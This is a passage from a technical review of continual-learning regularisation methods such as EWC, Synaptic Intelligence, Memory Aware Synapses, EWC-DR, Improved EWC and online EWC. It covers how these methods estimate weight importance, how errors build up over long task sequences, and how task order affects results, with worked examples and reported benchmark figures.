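The number of examples needed depends on the data. *Affect and Effect* (2026), which applies continual learning to recognising emotions from brain recordings, reports that the observed-label version needs at least about 500 examples to come close to the true Fisher information. When the data were noisy and the model did not fit well, even the true Fisher information approximated the curvature of the loss poorly.

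In another of Aryal's experiments, each hidden unit had one importance value, shared by all its incoming weights. The network's final accuracy was 79.5%, compared with 77.9% when every unit in a hidden layer had the same importance and 32.6% without any penalty. On this benchmark, most of the benefit came from having a penalty at all, and knowing which hidden units mattered added little.

### Synaptic Intelligence: credit along the training path

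EWC calculates importance after training on a task has ended. Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, calculate it during training. In each step, a weight's slope multiplied by its movement is approximately that weight's contribution to the change in the loss. Synaptic Intelligence (SI) adds up these contributions over the whole of training and divides the total by the square of the distance the weight has moved:

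$$\omega_i = -\sum_t \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i}(t)\, \Delta\theta_i(t), \qquad \Omega_i = \frac{\omega_i}{(\theta_i^{\text{end}} - \theta_i^{\text{start}})^2 + \xi}$$

The minus sign makes $\omega_i$ positive when changes to the weight have helped reduce the loss. The small constant $\xi$ prevents division by almost zero when a weight has hardly changed. The penalty is $c \sum_i \Omega_i (\theta_i - \theta_i^{\text{end}})^2$, where $c$ corresponds to $\lambda$.

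The earlier example with the old loss $\tfrac{1}{2}[100(w_1-1)^2 + (w_2-1)^2]$ shows why each weight's contribution is divided by its squared movement. Suppose training starts at $(0, 0)$ and ends at $(1, 1)$. Moving $w_1$ reduces the loss by 50, and moving $w_2$ reduces it by 0.5. Both weights have moved a distance of 1, so without $\xi$ their importances are 50 and 0.5. The penalty with $c = 1$ is then $50(w_1-1)^2 + 0.5(w_2-1)^2$, which equals the old loss. If $w_1$ had started at 0.9, its contribution would have been only 0.5, but dividing by its squared movement of 0.01 would again give 50.

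The constant $\xi$ makes SI underrate weights that were already close to their final values when training began, as is common in a pretrained network. With $\xi = 0.1$, the value Aryal used, a $w_1$ that started at 0.9 gets an importance of $0.5/0.11 \approx 4.5$ instead of 50.

SI needs no separate pass through the data and no gradient for each possible label, but its estimates are noisy because each gradient comes from a small batch. Zenke and colleagues note that this noise usually makes the importances too large, so $c$ typically has to be below 1.

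### Memory Aware Synapses: sensitivity of the output

Aljundi, Babiloni and colleagues (2017), in *Memory Aware Synapses*, measure how much the network's output changes when a weight changes, without reference to any loss. If $f_\theta(x)$ is the list of output values for input $x$, the importance of weight $i$ in Memory Aware Synapses (MAS) is

$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \left| \frac{\partial \lVert f_\theta(x) \rVert^2}{\partial \theta_i} \right|$$

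where $\lVert f_\theta(x) \rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared output values. Using this single number instead of each output separately means that one backward pass per example is enough.

The MAS formula does not use labels, so importance can be computed from any inputs, including those the network receives after deployment. Aljundi and colleagues give the example of a surveillance camera that always records the same kind of scene. Importances computed from its images would protect the knowledge needed for that kind of scene and let the network forget the rest. Unlike SI, MAS also works on a pretrained network whose training history is unavailable.

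Aljundi and colleagues gave another reason for leaving out the loss. At the end of training, the loss is near a minimum, so its gradients are close to zero, while the gradients of the output are not. Later work modified EWC to fix the same problem.

MAS also has a weakness, which Liu and Chang point out in *Elastic Weight Consolidation Done Right for Continual Learning*. A classifier produces one raw score, or logit, per class, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. If the logits for three classes are 8, 0 and −8, the first class gets a probability above 99.9% and the third about one in ten million. The third logit could rise to −3 without any noticeable effect on the prediction. Yet if MAS uses the logits as the output, it protects the weights that produce the −8 as strongly as those that produce the 8, because it considers only the magnitude of each logit, not its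 sign. Liu and Chang call this redundant protection, and it leaves the network less free to learn new tasks.

### Why the three measures often agree

EWC, SI and MAS have quite different motivations, but Benzing (2020) argues in *Unifying Regularisation Methods for Continual Learning* that SI and MAS both approximate the square root of the Fisher information.

SI tends to overestimate a weight's contribution to the fall in loss because it measures the slope on the same small batch that training used to compute the update. If the batch's slope is $g + \sigma$, where $g$ is the true slope and $\sigma$ is the noise, then a step size of 1 moves the weight by $-(g + \sigma)$. The correct contribution is $g(g+\sigma)$, but SI records $(g+\sigma)^2$, which is larger by $\sigma^2$ on average. In Benzing's measurements, this excess was five to six times larger than the correct contribution.

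Benzing and Zenke's group both trained with Adam, which divides each step by $\sqrt{v}$, where $v$ is a running average of the squared slopes. Each step therefore adds an amount proportional to $(g+\sigma)^2/\sqrt{v}$ to SI's importance score, and these amounts sum to roughly $v/\sqrt{v} = \sqrt{v}$ over training. Since $v$ is a rough estimate of the Fisher information, the score is approximately the square root of the Fisher information.

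For MAS, Benzing treats the probabilities as the network's output. When the network is confident, the sum of squared probabilities depends almost entirely on the most likely label, and the sum's slope is about twice the slope of that label's log probability. MAS therefore averages the absolute values of roughly the same slopes that the Fisher information squares and averages. If the slopes follow a bell curve centred near zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times the square root of their average square.

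Benzing tested the argument by splitting SI into a version without the excess and a version that measures only the excess. If SI worked because of the credit it assigns along the training path, the second version should have failed.

| Importance measure | Permuted MNIST, 10 tasks | Split CIFAR-10/100, 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SI | 97.2% | 74.4% |
| SI, excess only | 97.2% | 75.1% |
| SI, excess removed | 96.3% | 72.5% |
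| MAS | 97.3% | 73.7% |
| Square root of the Fisher information | 97.1% | 73.5% |
| Fisher information (EWC) | 97.1% | 73.1% |

The excess alone did as well as full SI or slightly better, and removing it made the results worse. SI's importances were also almost perfectly correlated with $\sqrt{v}$ on Permuted MNIST, but the correlation weakened on the later CIFAR tasks, where a strong penalty disturbed the updates.

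Taking the square root makes a method less selective. In the two-weight example, Fisher importances of 100 and 1 would become 10 and 1. Benzing knows of no theoretical reason to prefer the square root here. The results in the table don't provide a practical reason either, since the square root scored only 0.4 points above the Fisher information on CIFAR and the same on MNIST.

The theory also predicts that SI should perform worse with large batches, because they contain less noise. With batches of 2,048 examples, SI's accuracy on CIFAR fell to 70.0%, while Benzing's own method, Second-Order Synapses, reached 74.4%. In its simplest form, this method uses $\sqrt{v}$ as the importance. For large batches, where $v$ is a worse estimate of the Fisher information, it uses a similar but more accurate estimate. Adam stores $v$ anyway, so with small batches a usable importance estimate takes almost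 no extra computation. *Fishers for Free?* (Li, Dangel and colleagues, 2025) develops the same idea to replace the usual estimate, which takes a separate pass over a few hundred or thousand examples.

### Why confident predictions get almost no importance

In a classifier trained with the usual loss, the slope of the loss with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

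where $p_k$ is the predicted probability, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. Every gradient in the network passes through this difference on its way back from the loss. With observed labels, an example's contribution to the importance of the output weights is $(p_k - y_k)^2$ times the square of the weight's input.

If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, this factor is $0.1^2 = 0.01$. At a probability of 0.999 it is $0.001^2 = 0.000001$, which is 10,000 times smaller. Increasing $\lambda$ scales all importances equally, so it does not change this ratio. The weights that EWC protects therefore depend mostly on the few examples for which the network gives the correct class a low probability.

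The exact Fisher information fades more slowly as the network becomes more confident. Averaging $(p_k - y_k)^2$ over the possible labels, weighted by the network's predicted probabilities, gives $p_k(1-p_k)$. This is 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 and about 0.001 at 0.999, a ratio of 90 instead of 10,000. Sampling labels from the same probabilities gives the same average, but at 0.999 the factor is 0.000001 for 999 draws in 1,000 and almost 1 for the remaining one, so a small sample will usually miss nearly all of the importance.

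The small importance values are defensible only close to the anchor, where slight changes to the weights barely affect a confident prediction. Training on a new task can move the weights far enough to flip that prediction.

### Reversing the logits

Liu and Chang's fix, EWC-DR (for "done right"), reverses the sign of every logit before computing the importances but otherwise leaves EWC unchanged. When the original network gives the correct class a very high probability, the reversed network gives it a very low one, so the gradient is large. With two classes, a probability of 0.999 becomes 0.001, and the squared gradient with respect to the correct class's logit rises from 0.000001 to 0.998.

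One test measured importance on images from a single class of CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. The output weights for that class had a total importance of 0.2 under EWC, 25.5 under MAS and 41.4 under EWC-DR. The output weights for an unrelated class had a total importance of 18.1 under MAS and 11.1 under EWC-DR.

The main tests were class-incremental and used no stored examples. In one, a network learned 50 of the 100 classes in ImageNet-Subset, a dataset of larger photographs, and then the other 50 in ten increments of five.

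| Method | Final accuracy on all 100 classes |
|---|---|
| SI | 4.80% |
| EWC | 5.76% |
| MAS | 13.72% |
| EWC-DR | 58.94% |

A network that recognised only the last five classes would score 5%, so plain EWC had kept almost nothing. One that recognised the first 50 classes perfectly and no others would score 50%, so EWC-DR must have learned some of the later classes too. The advantage is smaller when the tasks are equal in size. EWC-DR raised final accuracy from 10.6% to 35.0% with ten tasks of ten classes each, and from 5.3% to 17.2% with twenty tasks of five.

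EWC-DR also helped when a pretrained model that answers questions about images learned four tasks in turn. By the end, the model had lost 91% of its gain on the second task with plain EWC and 27% with EWC-DR. It learned the last task equally well with both methods.

Two features of these experiments make plain EWC look weaker than it needs to. Liu and Chang built their tests on PyCIL, and their code uses the crudest of the five estimators, which squares the gradients of whole batches. They also plot accuracy against $\lambda$ for EWC-DR but not for plain EWC. They did not test the exact Fisher information, which shrinks far less when predictions are confident. It gained less than two points over the batch version in van de Ven's tests, but those tests were much easier.

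### Improved EWC: a penalty derived from a constraint

In *Improved Elastic Weight Consolidation as an Optimization Constraint for Continual Learning*, Wiest (2026) starts by asking what a penalty should preserve. The paper treats retraining as a constrained problem of minimising the loss on the new data while keeping some chosen property of the old behaviour fixed.

Suppose the property is the loss on each old example. Let $\delta$ be the change in the weights and $g_n$ the gradient of the loss on old example $n$. For small changes, that loss shifts by about $g_n \cdot \delta$. Replacing the strict constraint with a penalty on the squared shift, averaged over the examples, gives

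$$\frac{\lambda}{2N} \sum_n (g_n \cdot \delta)^2$$

The diagonal part of this expression is exactly EWC with observed labels. The derivation uses neither Bayes' rule nor curvature, so it justifies the observed-label version independently. It also shows why that version protects confident examples poorly, since their loss hardly changes at first even when their output changes a great deal.

Wiest therefore preserves something else. Many different outputs give the same loss on an example, and together they form a level set, like a contour line on a map. Improved EWC (IEWC) penalises the distance that the output moves away from its contour line. On a gentle slope, a small change in height means a long walk, so the distance is the change in loss divided by the steepness. The steepness is the length of the vector $r_n = p - y$, which leads to the importance

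$$\Omega_i = \frac{1}{N} \sum_n \frac{g_{n,i}^2}{\lVert r_n \rVert^2 + \tau}$$

The constant $\tau$ prevents division by zero. Wiest sets it to 1% of the median of $\lVert r_n \rVert^2$ over the old examples.

With two classes, the factors for the logit of the labelled class are as follows.

| Probability of the labelled class | EWC, observed labels | EWC, exact | EWC-DR | IEWC, with $\tau = 0$ |
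|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.001 | 0.998 | 0.5 |

EWC-DR reverses the order in which observed-label EWC ranks examples, so the examples the network gets most wrong count least. IEWC gives all examples equal influence before $\tau$ is applied. If the median example has a probability of 0.9, $\tau$ reduces the factor for an example at 0.999 to about 0.005. This is a hundredth of the factor at 0.9, about the same ratio as in the exact Fisher information. Wiest's formula also works for losses other than classification, where EWC-DR's reversal of logits has no meaning.

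For the main test, Wiest fixed the procedure in advance and chose each method's $\lambda$ on separate validation data. A pretrained image model learned the 200 classes of ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, paintings and other renditions, in ten tasks of 20 classes. Over ten class orders, IEWC reached 66.2% accuracy and observed-label EWC 64.2%, a difference of 2.00 points (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 3.07). Training without a penalty gave 28.1%, and joint training on all classes gave 82.0%.

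The gain is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Both methods did best with the largest $\lambda$ Wiest tried, so a stronger penalty might have helped either one. In a single validation run, making $\tau$ a hundred times larger improved IEWC by a further 2.6 points, which suggests that treating all examples almost alike is not the best setting.

IEWC showed no clear gain over EWC on three tasks from TRACE, a benchmark of language tasks. It scored 0.11 points lower, with an interval for the difference from −1.48 to 1.27. Neither method had much room to improve, since EWC scored 57.0%, the same as training without a penalty, and joint training reached only 63.9%.

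### Where the two repairs conflict

Wiest also ran an earlier, less strict round of experiments, in which he chose each method's settings using the same scores he reports. In that round, EWC-DR scored 56.9% on ImageNet-R, below plain EWC's 59.8%, while IEWC reached 63.3%. EWC-DR's lower score needs an explanation, because it did much better than EWC in Liu and Chang's tests.

| | Liu and Chang | Wiest |
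|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-18, trained from scratch | ViT-B/16, pretrained, with LoRA |
| Classes | 50, then ten increments of 5 | ten tasks of 20 |
| Gradients squared | after averaging over a batch | separately for each example |
| Final accuracy, plain EWC | 5.8% | 59.8% |
| Final accuracy, EWC-DR | 58.9% | 56.9% |

EWC-DR's accuracy is similar in the two studies, although the datasets differ. Plain EWC failed completely in one study and worked well in the other, so EWC-DR's advantage over it was much larger in the study where it failed.

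Several differences could explain why EWC worked for Wiest. Liu and Chang trained for 200 epochs (passes through the data) on the first classes and 180 on each later group, which leaves a network very confident about its training examples. Wiest's main test on ImageNet-R used only two epochs per task, so fewer gradients would have vanished. A pretrained model that changes only through LoRA, in which each weight update is the product of two small matrices, also has less freedom to move away from the anchor. Wiest also searched for a good $\lambda$ for every method and chose 333 for EWC and 3 for EWC-DR, which suggests that the search made up for much of the difference in scale between the two kinds of importance. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters most.

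The reversal is also weak evidence because the gap is 2.9 points, while plain EWC's results had a standard deviation of 3.4 points between runs. In Wiest's image segmentation test, where the model labels each pixel, EWC-DR scored 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. Plain EWC scored 0.09, barely above training without a penalty, and IEWC scored 0.47.

The main ImageNet-R test also limits Benzing's conclusion that the measures are nearly equivalent. MAS reached only 46.0% there, 18 points below EWC, although the two had performed almost identically on Benzing's smaller benchmarks.

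### Mislabelled examples

If hard examples dominate the importances, mislabelled ones should dominate them even more, because a network that has learned the true pattern gives the wrong label a low probability. Wiest tested this on a small network that sorted 512 points into two classes, after flipping some of the labels. With 5% of the labels flipped, observed-label EWC mostly protected the network's behaviour on the mislabelled points, which accounted for 78% of the total importance. In IEWC they accounted for 5%.

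A larger test used CIFAR-100 with random wrong labels in the training data and correct labels in the test data.

| Method | No wrong labels | 10% wrong | 25% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| EWC, observed labels | 56.2% | 51.3% | 27.7% |
| EWC-DR | 59.3% | 53.1% | 46.0% |
| IEWC | 59.8% | 56.4% | 53.2% |

With a quarter of the labels wrong, EWC lost half of its accuracy and IEWC lost about a ninth. EWC-DR's loss was in between, probably because it gives little weight to examples whose labels the network assigns a low probability. These results come from the best configuration of each method, so the absolute accuracies may be somewhat high, but a gap of 25 points is too large to be explained by that.

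Wiest did not include the exact Fisher information in this comparison. The exact version never uses the dataset's labels, so a wrong label can affect it only through what the network has learned. In the two-class table, an example whose label has a probability of 0.1 contributes 0.09 in the exact version and 0.81 with observed labels. Computing the Fisher information as defined may therefore provide some of the protection against wrong labels without a new method.

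## Long sequences of tasks and the errors that build up

When EWC learns a third task, it has two old tasks to protect and two earlier sets of weights that could serve as anchors. Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggested using either a separate penalty for each old task or one combined penalty, since the sum of two quadratic penalties is itself quadratic. The two options give different results if the combined penalty is anchored only to the latest weights.

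### One penalty per task, or one for all

Take a single weight $w$ and three tasks with losses $\tfrac{1}{2}w^2$, $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-2)^2$ and $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-4)^2$, whose optima are 0, 2 and 4. Each loss has a curvature of 1, so each task gives the weight an importance of 1. Training on all three together would end at $w = 2$.

With $\lambda = 1$, training on task A ends at 0, and training on task B with a penalty around 0 ends at 1, halfway between the two optima. On task C, separate penalties pull the weight towards both 0 and 1:

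$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-0)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-1)^2$$

The minimum is the mean of 4, 0 and 1, which is 1.67. A single penalty around the latest weight, with the two importances added up, gives

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(w-4)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1+1)(w-1)^2$$

and ends at 2, the joint optimum.

Huszár explains why separate penalties give a different result from a single penalty. The weight of 1 reached after task B is already a compromise between tasks A and B, so a penalty around it includes task A's influence. Adding another penalty around 0, the best weight for task A, counts task A twice. In the example, separate penalties make the final weight an average in which A counts for one half, C for one third and B for only one sixth. If the tasks arrive in the opposite order, separate penalties give a final weight of 2.33, while the single penalty still gives 2.

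For a long sequence, Huszár's version of the loss for task $T$ is

$$L(\theta) = L_T(\theta) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i \Big(\sum_{t<T} \lambda_t F_{t,i}\Big)(\theta_i - \theta^*_{T-1,i})^2$$

The single penalty needs one anchor and one running total of importances, however many tasks there are. Huszár also derived a corrected form with separate penalties, which shifts each penalty's centre to remove the double counting. In the example, B's centre moves from 1 to 2, which is B's own optimum. If an old dataset becomes available again, this form lets one drop that dataset's penalty and train on the data as if they were new.

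In real networks, replacing the separate penalties for each task with a single one matters less than the example suggests. Ritter and colleagues found that a single penalty kept accuracy higher over 50 pixel shufflings of MNIST, especially with diagonal importances. On a sequence of five image datasets, however, the diagonal versions reached almost the same accuracy, 82.7% with a single penalty and 83.0% with separate ones. Huszár notes that tuning $\lambda$ separately for each task can hide the bias towards earlier tasks by giving later tasks more weight.

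A single penalty no longer ties the weights to the first anchor, so the network can drift away from the oldest tasks if the approximation is poor. Schwarz, Luketina and colleagues (2018), in *Progress & Compress*, saw this in a very small network trained on five shufflings of MNIST, where separate penalties preserved the first task better than a single one did.

### Letting old importances fade

Adding up importances makes the network steadily stiffer. Schwarz and colleagues therefore shrink the running total by a factor $\gamma$, slightly below 1, at each new task. Their method, online EWC, uses

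$$L(\theta) = L_T(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i \gamma F^{\text{total}}_{T-1,i}\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_{T-1,i})^2, \qquad F^{\text{total}}_{T,i} = \gamma F^{\text{total}}_{T-1,i} + F_{T,i}$$

The method also rescales each task's importances to a common size, so that no task dominates just because its Fisher values are large. It requires a signal when the task changes, but not a label for which task is running.

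With $\gamma = 0.5$, the one-weight example ends at 2.86 instead of 2, because A counts a quarter as much as C and B half as much. Earlier tasks lose influence more slowly when $\gamma$ is nearer 1. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and equally important tasks, the total importance cannot exceed 20 times the importance from one task. By the fiftieth task, the importances from the first have shrunk to about 8% of their original value.

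Schwarz and colleagues tested this on Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters, treating each of its 50 alphabets as a task. The network went through the whole sequence up to five times. The accuracies are averages over five random orders of the alphabets.

| Method | After one pass | After five passes | Stored parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 26.2% | 60.7% | 217,000 |
| EWC, one penalty per task | 67.3% | 76.0% | 11.1 million |
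| Online EWC, $\gamma = 0.95$ | 70.0% | 79.2% | 446,000 |
| A separate network per alphabet | 88.3% | – | 5.7 million |

Online EWC performed at least as well as the original EWC with about a twenty-fifth of the storage. Both versions still performed well below separate networks, and by the end the original EWC stored twice as many parameters as those networks did.

Fading importances did not solve the loss of plasticity. In another test, the program learned one Atari game after training on one to five others. Without a penalty, it reached 98% to 125% of the score of a network trained on that game alone. With either version of EWC, it reached only 49% to 57%. EWC's score was already 55% after a single earlier game and still 54% after five, so most of the damage must have come from the first penalty rather than from the accumulation of importances, which Schwarz and colleagues blame.

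### What a diagonal penalty ignores

EWC's importances also contain an error that grows with the number of tasks. It appears in the earlier example, where the loss $(w_1 + w_2 - 2)^2$ depends only on the sum of the weights. If this is the loss for task A and the anchor is at $(1, 1)$, the diagonal penalty is the sum of the squared changes in the two weights.

| Change in the weights | True rise in A's loss | Diagonal penalty |
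|---|---|---|
| $(1, -1)$ | 0 | 2 |
| $(1, 1)$ | 4 | 2 |

The penalty discourages a harmless weight change, and for a harmful one it is only half the actual increase in loss on earlier tasks. Doubling $\lambda$ corrects the penalty for the harmful change but also doubles it for the harmless one, so no value of $\lambda$ makes both correct.

The diagonal penalty underestimates the rise in loss by more as the number of weights grows. For example, if each of 100 weights grows by 0.1, their sum grows by 10. If the loss rises by the square of that change, it rises by 100, but the diagonal penalty is only 1. This helps explain why the best $\lambda$ is often far above 1, the value the derivation implies.

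Diagonal methods penalise some weight changes that would not harm earlier tasks, and these penalties add up over a sequence. After ten tasks that all depend on $w_1 + w_2$, the diagonal penalty on the move $(1, -1)$ is 20, although the move harms none of them. A diagonal method can therefore prevent a network from learning new tasks even when it still has plenty of capacity.

### Including the interactions

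A full table of interactions is too large to store, but the weights within one layer have a structure that makes it compressible. A layer multiplies its input vector $a$ by a weight matrix $W$. For a single example, the interaction between the weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$ is

$$\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial W_{ij}\, \partial W_{kl}} = a_j a_l \, H_{ik}$$

where $H$ is the curvature of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. Every entry is thus the product of an entry from a small table of inputs and an entry from a small table of output curvatures. Mathematicians call such a combination a Kronecker product. In the two-weight case, with both inputs equal to 1 and an output curvature of 2, it gives 2 for all four entries, which is exactly right.

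Ritter and colleagues use this factorisation in place of EWC's diagonal. The first layer of their MNIST network had 78,400 weights. A full table for it would need 6.1 billion entries, while the two factors need about 625,000, or roughly eight per weight. The method still ignores interactions between layers. It also averages the two factors separately over the data, which is accurate only if they are unrelated. A sum of two Kronecker products is generally not a Kronecker product, so over many tasks the method must either store a pair of factors for each task or approximate again.

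After training on 50 shuffled versions of MNIST, the network with the factored penalty kept its average accuracy above 90%, close to that of joint training. On a sequence of five image datasets, ending with the CIFAR-10 photographs, it averaged 85.4%, against 82.7% with the diagonal penalty. The network with the diagonal penalty mostly kept its accuracy on the first three datasets but reached only 53.8% on CIFAR-10, against 59.1% with the factored penalty. In a test with only two tasks, the factored penalty's advantage was small.

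Another remedy keeps the diagonal but changes the coordinates. In the example, let $u = (w_1 + w_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $v = (w_1 - w_2)/\sqrt{2}$. Task A's loss then has a curvature of 4 along $u$ and 0 along $v$, with no interaction between them, so a diagonal penalty is exact. *Rotate your Networks* (Liu, Masana and colleagues, 2018) does this for every layer by inserting a fixed rotation before and after its weight matrix. The rotations leave the network's output unchanged, and the method computes them from the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs.

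In one layer of a small MNIST network, rotation raised the diagonal's share of the Fisher matrix's energy (its total size) from 40.8% to 74.4%, so some interactions between parameters remained off the diagonal. When the network learned half of the ten digits and then the other half, rotated EWC beat plain EWC at every $\lambda$ tested. The rotations change with each new task, and Liu and colleagues keep only the importances from the latest task, which worked better for them than keeping one penalty per task.

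### Projecting the update instead of penalising it

Orthogonal gradient descent leaves the loss unchanged and removes the part of each step that would harm old tasks. It stores gradients of the network's outputs on those tasks and subtracts from each new gradient any component along them. In the two-weight example, the stored gradient points along $(1, 1)$, so the weights can move only along $(1, -1)$. If the new loss is $(w_1 - 3)^2$, training goes from $(1, 1)$ to $(3, -1)$, where both losses are zero.

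In *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026) use the Fisher information to define the angles and distances for the projection. A step then counts as small if it barely changes the network's predictions, however far the weights move.

Their published formula does not guarantee this kind of orthogonality. With one weight and one stored gradient, any step changes the old output, so the projection should remove the whole new gradient. Instead, the formula multiplies the gradient by $1 - F_{\text{new}}$, where $F_{\text{new}}$ is the weight's Fisher information on the new task. That factor is zero only if $F_{\text{new}}$ is 1.

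The method nevertheless beat EWC and orthogonal gradient descent on Split MNIST and Split CIFAR-10. It performed about as well as EWC on rotated digits and poorly on shuffled ones. In practice, Garg and colleagues use the diagonal Fisher information, so the method captures the interactions only through the stored gradients. They keep 80 gradients per task, each as large as the network, and training takes 40% to 80% longer than with EWC. The sequences had at most ten tasks, and training time grows with each added task.

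### Why a quadratic misleads far from the anchor

Even a quadratic penalty that included every interaction between pairs of weights would approximate the old loss well only near the anchor. Suppose a single weight $w$ is the logit for the correct one of two classes, so that the loss is $\log(1 + e^{-w})$, and training ended at $w = 5$, with 99.3% confidence. The curvature there is about 0.0066. If later training moves the weight to −5, the loss on the old example rises by 5.0, but the penalty is only 0.33. Moving the weight to 15 would incur the same penalty, although it would slightly lower the old loss.

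In a long sequence the problem can grow, because the running total includes importances measured at weights the network left many tasks ago.

Ritter and colleagues tested how much these outdated measurements matter by recomputing the curvature for all earlier tasks at the latest weights after each task, which requires the old data. Accuracy over the 50 shufflings did not change significantly, and on the five image datasets the factored penalty scored 85.35% with recomputed curvature and 85.40% without. In these tests, ignoring interactions between weights reduced accuracy far more than using old measurements did. The penalty with recomputed curvature is still a quadratic fitted at a single point, so the test does not rule out errors from the quadratic approximation.

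Henning, Cervera and colleagues (2021), in *Posterior Meta-Replay for Continual Learning*, argue that approximation errors compound because each approximation starts from the previous one. Exact Bayesian updates would give the same result whatever the order of the tasks. With approximations, the current penalty may keep the network from reaching a solution that joint training finds easily, depending on the order of the tasks and how similar they are.

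### What theory proves for linear models

Researchers can prove how errors behave over long sequences if the model is linear. Levinstein, Attia and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization*, study a model that meets tasks drawn at random from a fixed collection. For each task, it minimises

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert X_t w - y_t \rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda_t}{2}\lVert w - w_{t-1} \rVert^2$$

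where $X_t$ contains the inputs and $y_t$ the correct outputs. The penalty is uniform across weights. The main condition is that some set of weights $w_*$ fits every task perfectly, which excludes conflicts like the one between the optima 0, 2 and 4.

The exact solution for each task shows what the penalty does:

$$w_t = w_{t-1} - (X_t^\top X_t + \lambda_t I)^{-1} X_t^\top (X_t w_{t-1} - y_t)$$

With a large $\lambda_t$, this is almost a single gradient step of length $1/\lambda_t$. In their proof, Levinstein and colleagues instead show that, for any positive $\lambda_t$, training on a task is equivalent to exactly one gradient step on a modified version of its loss. Learning a sequence of tasks under a penalty therefore behaves like ordinary training with each task as one example, and a stronger penalty acts like a lower learning rate.

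The table gives upper bounds on the expected loss, averaged over all tasks in the collection, after training on $k$ tasks. The last two bounds are in units of $R^2 \lVert w_0 - w_* \rVert^2$, where $w_0$ is the starting point and $R$ is the largest factor by which any task's inputs can stretch a vector.

| Training | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| No penalty, each task trained to convergence | proportional to $1/k^{1/4}$ |
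| Fixed $\lambda = R^2(\ln k - 1)$ | $5 \ln k / k$ |
| Rising $\lambda_t = \frac{13R^2}{3} \cdot \frac{k+1}{k-t+2}$ | $20/(k+1)$ |

No method can guarantee a rate better than $1/k$ in this setting, so the rising schedule is optimal up to a constant. Its last $\lambda$ is $(k+1)/2$ times its first. Because of the constants, the bound for the fixed strength is slightly lower up to about 50 tasks, and the rising schedule has the better guarantee only beyond that. Both formulas require knowing the number of tasks in advance. Taking fewer gradient steps on each later task, without any penalty, gives the same optimal rate.

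These are worst-case bounds, and Levinstein and colleagues did not test the schedules on standard benchmarks. They also leave open whether training without a penalty could match the rate. If it could, the penalty would only have made the proof easier. A penalty with the full Fisher matrix from all earlier tasks would keep the loss on those tasks at exactly zero, but storing the matrix would take memory that grows with the square of the number of weights.

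The rising schedule and online EWC, which limits how stiff the network can become, rest on different assumptions about the tasks. If one solution fits every task, the weights need to move less and less as they approach it, so growing stiffness does no harm. If the tasks conflict or exceed the network's capacity, the weights must change a lot late in the sequence, and growing stiffness prevents this.

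Other analyses allow noisy labels but restrict the tasks differently. Levinstein and colleagues describe a fixed-design analysis by Li and co-workers, which treats the inputs as given and the labels as random. It covers two tasks and finds a trade-off between forgetting and intransigence. Zhao and co-workers cover longer sequences and derive a penalty that grows with the sum of the tasks' input covariances, much as EWC's importances add up. Both analyses assume that these covariances commute, so the tasks' important directions lie along the same axes. This assumption leaves noise as the only cause of forgetting. It also rules out a task that depends on $w_1 + w_2$ followed by one that depends on $w_1$ alone, which is the kind of interference a diagonal penalty handles badly.

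### Task order and the division of the data

Task order affects how well a network does, whether or not it is trained with a penalty. On Omniglot, after one pass, the standard deviation of accuracy across task orders was 4.7 points for EWC, 3.2 for online EWC and 4.6 without a penalty.

*Affect and Effect*, the study of emotion recognition from brain recordings, treats each person as a task and compares online EWC ($\gamma = 0.9$) with SI and MAS. SI's importances grew roughly in proportion to the number of people, while the changes to the weights shrank sharply. On one of the two datasets, final average accuracy was 34.9% with EWC and 29.7% without a penalty. However, none of the methods reliably improved predictions for people the network had never seen.

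The experimenters then kept the same training group and the same unseen person for each dataset, and shuffled the training order five times. The table gives the lowest and highest F1 scores for that person, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | DREAMER, four emotion classes | SEED, three emotion classes |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.17 to 0.30 | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| EWC | 0.16 to 0.28 | 0.32 to 0.59 |
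| SI | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.43 to 0.54 |
| MAS | 0.11 to 0.29 | 0.33 to 0.52 |

*Affect and Effect* attributes the variation to penalties that keep the network close to what it learned from the first people in the sequence. But on DREAMER, scores varied more without a penalty than with EWC or SI, and on SEED only EWC varied clearly more than plain training. With five orders and one unseen person per dataset, the table shows that order matters but gives little evidence that the penalties are the cause.

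How the data are divided into tasks can decide whether a penalty helps. In *Elastic Weight Consolidation for Knowledge Graph Continual Learning*, a stronger penalty reduced forgetting under one division of the facts and increased it under the other. When each task had its own types of relation, plain training forgot 12.6%, nearly twice as much as EWC with $\lambda = 10$. When the same facts were divided at random, plain training forgot only 2.8%, little more than half as much as EWC.

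The experimenters take the smaller gap between the two divisions under EWC as a sign that the method handles both, but the gap shrinks partly because EWC lowers performance on the random division. A likely reason is that each random task contains nearly all the relation types, so plain training keeps practising the earlier material, and EWC's penalty slows changes that would have improved performance.

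## Holding the model's outputs near those of the earlier model

An output penalty compares the new model's predictions with the earlier model's throughout training, so it measures directly how far the predictions have drifted. A weight penalty only estimates this drift, and the estimate becomes unreliable when the weights move far from their earlier values.

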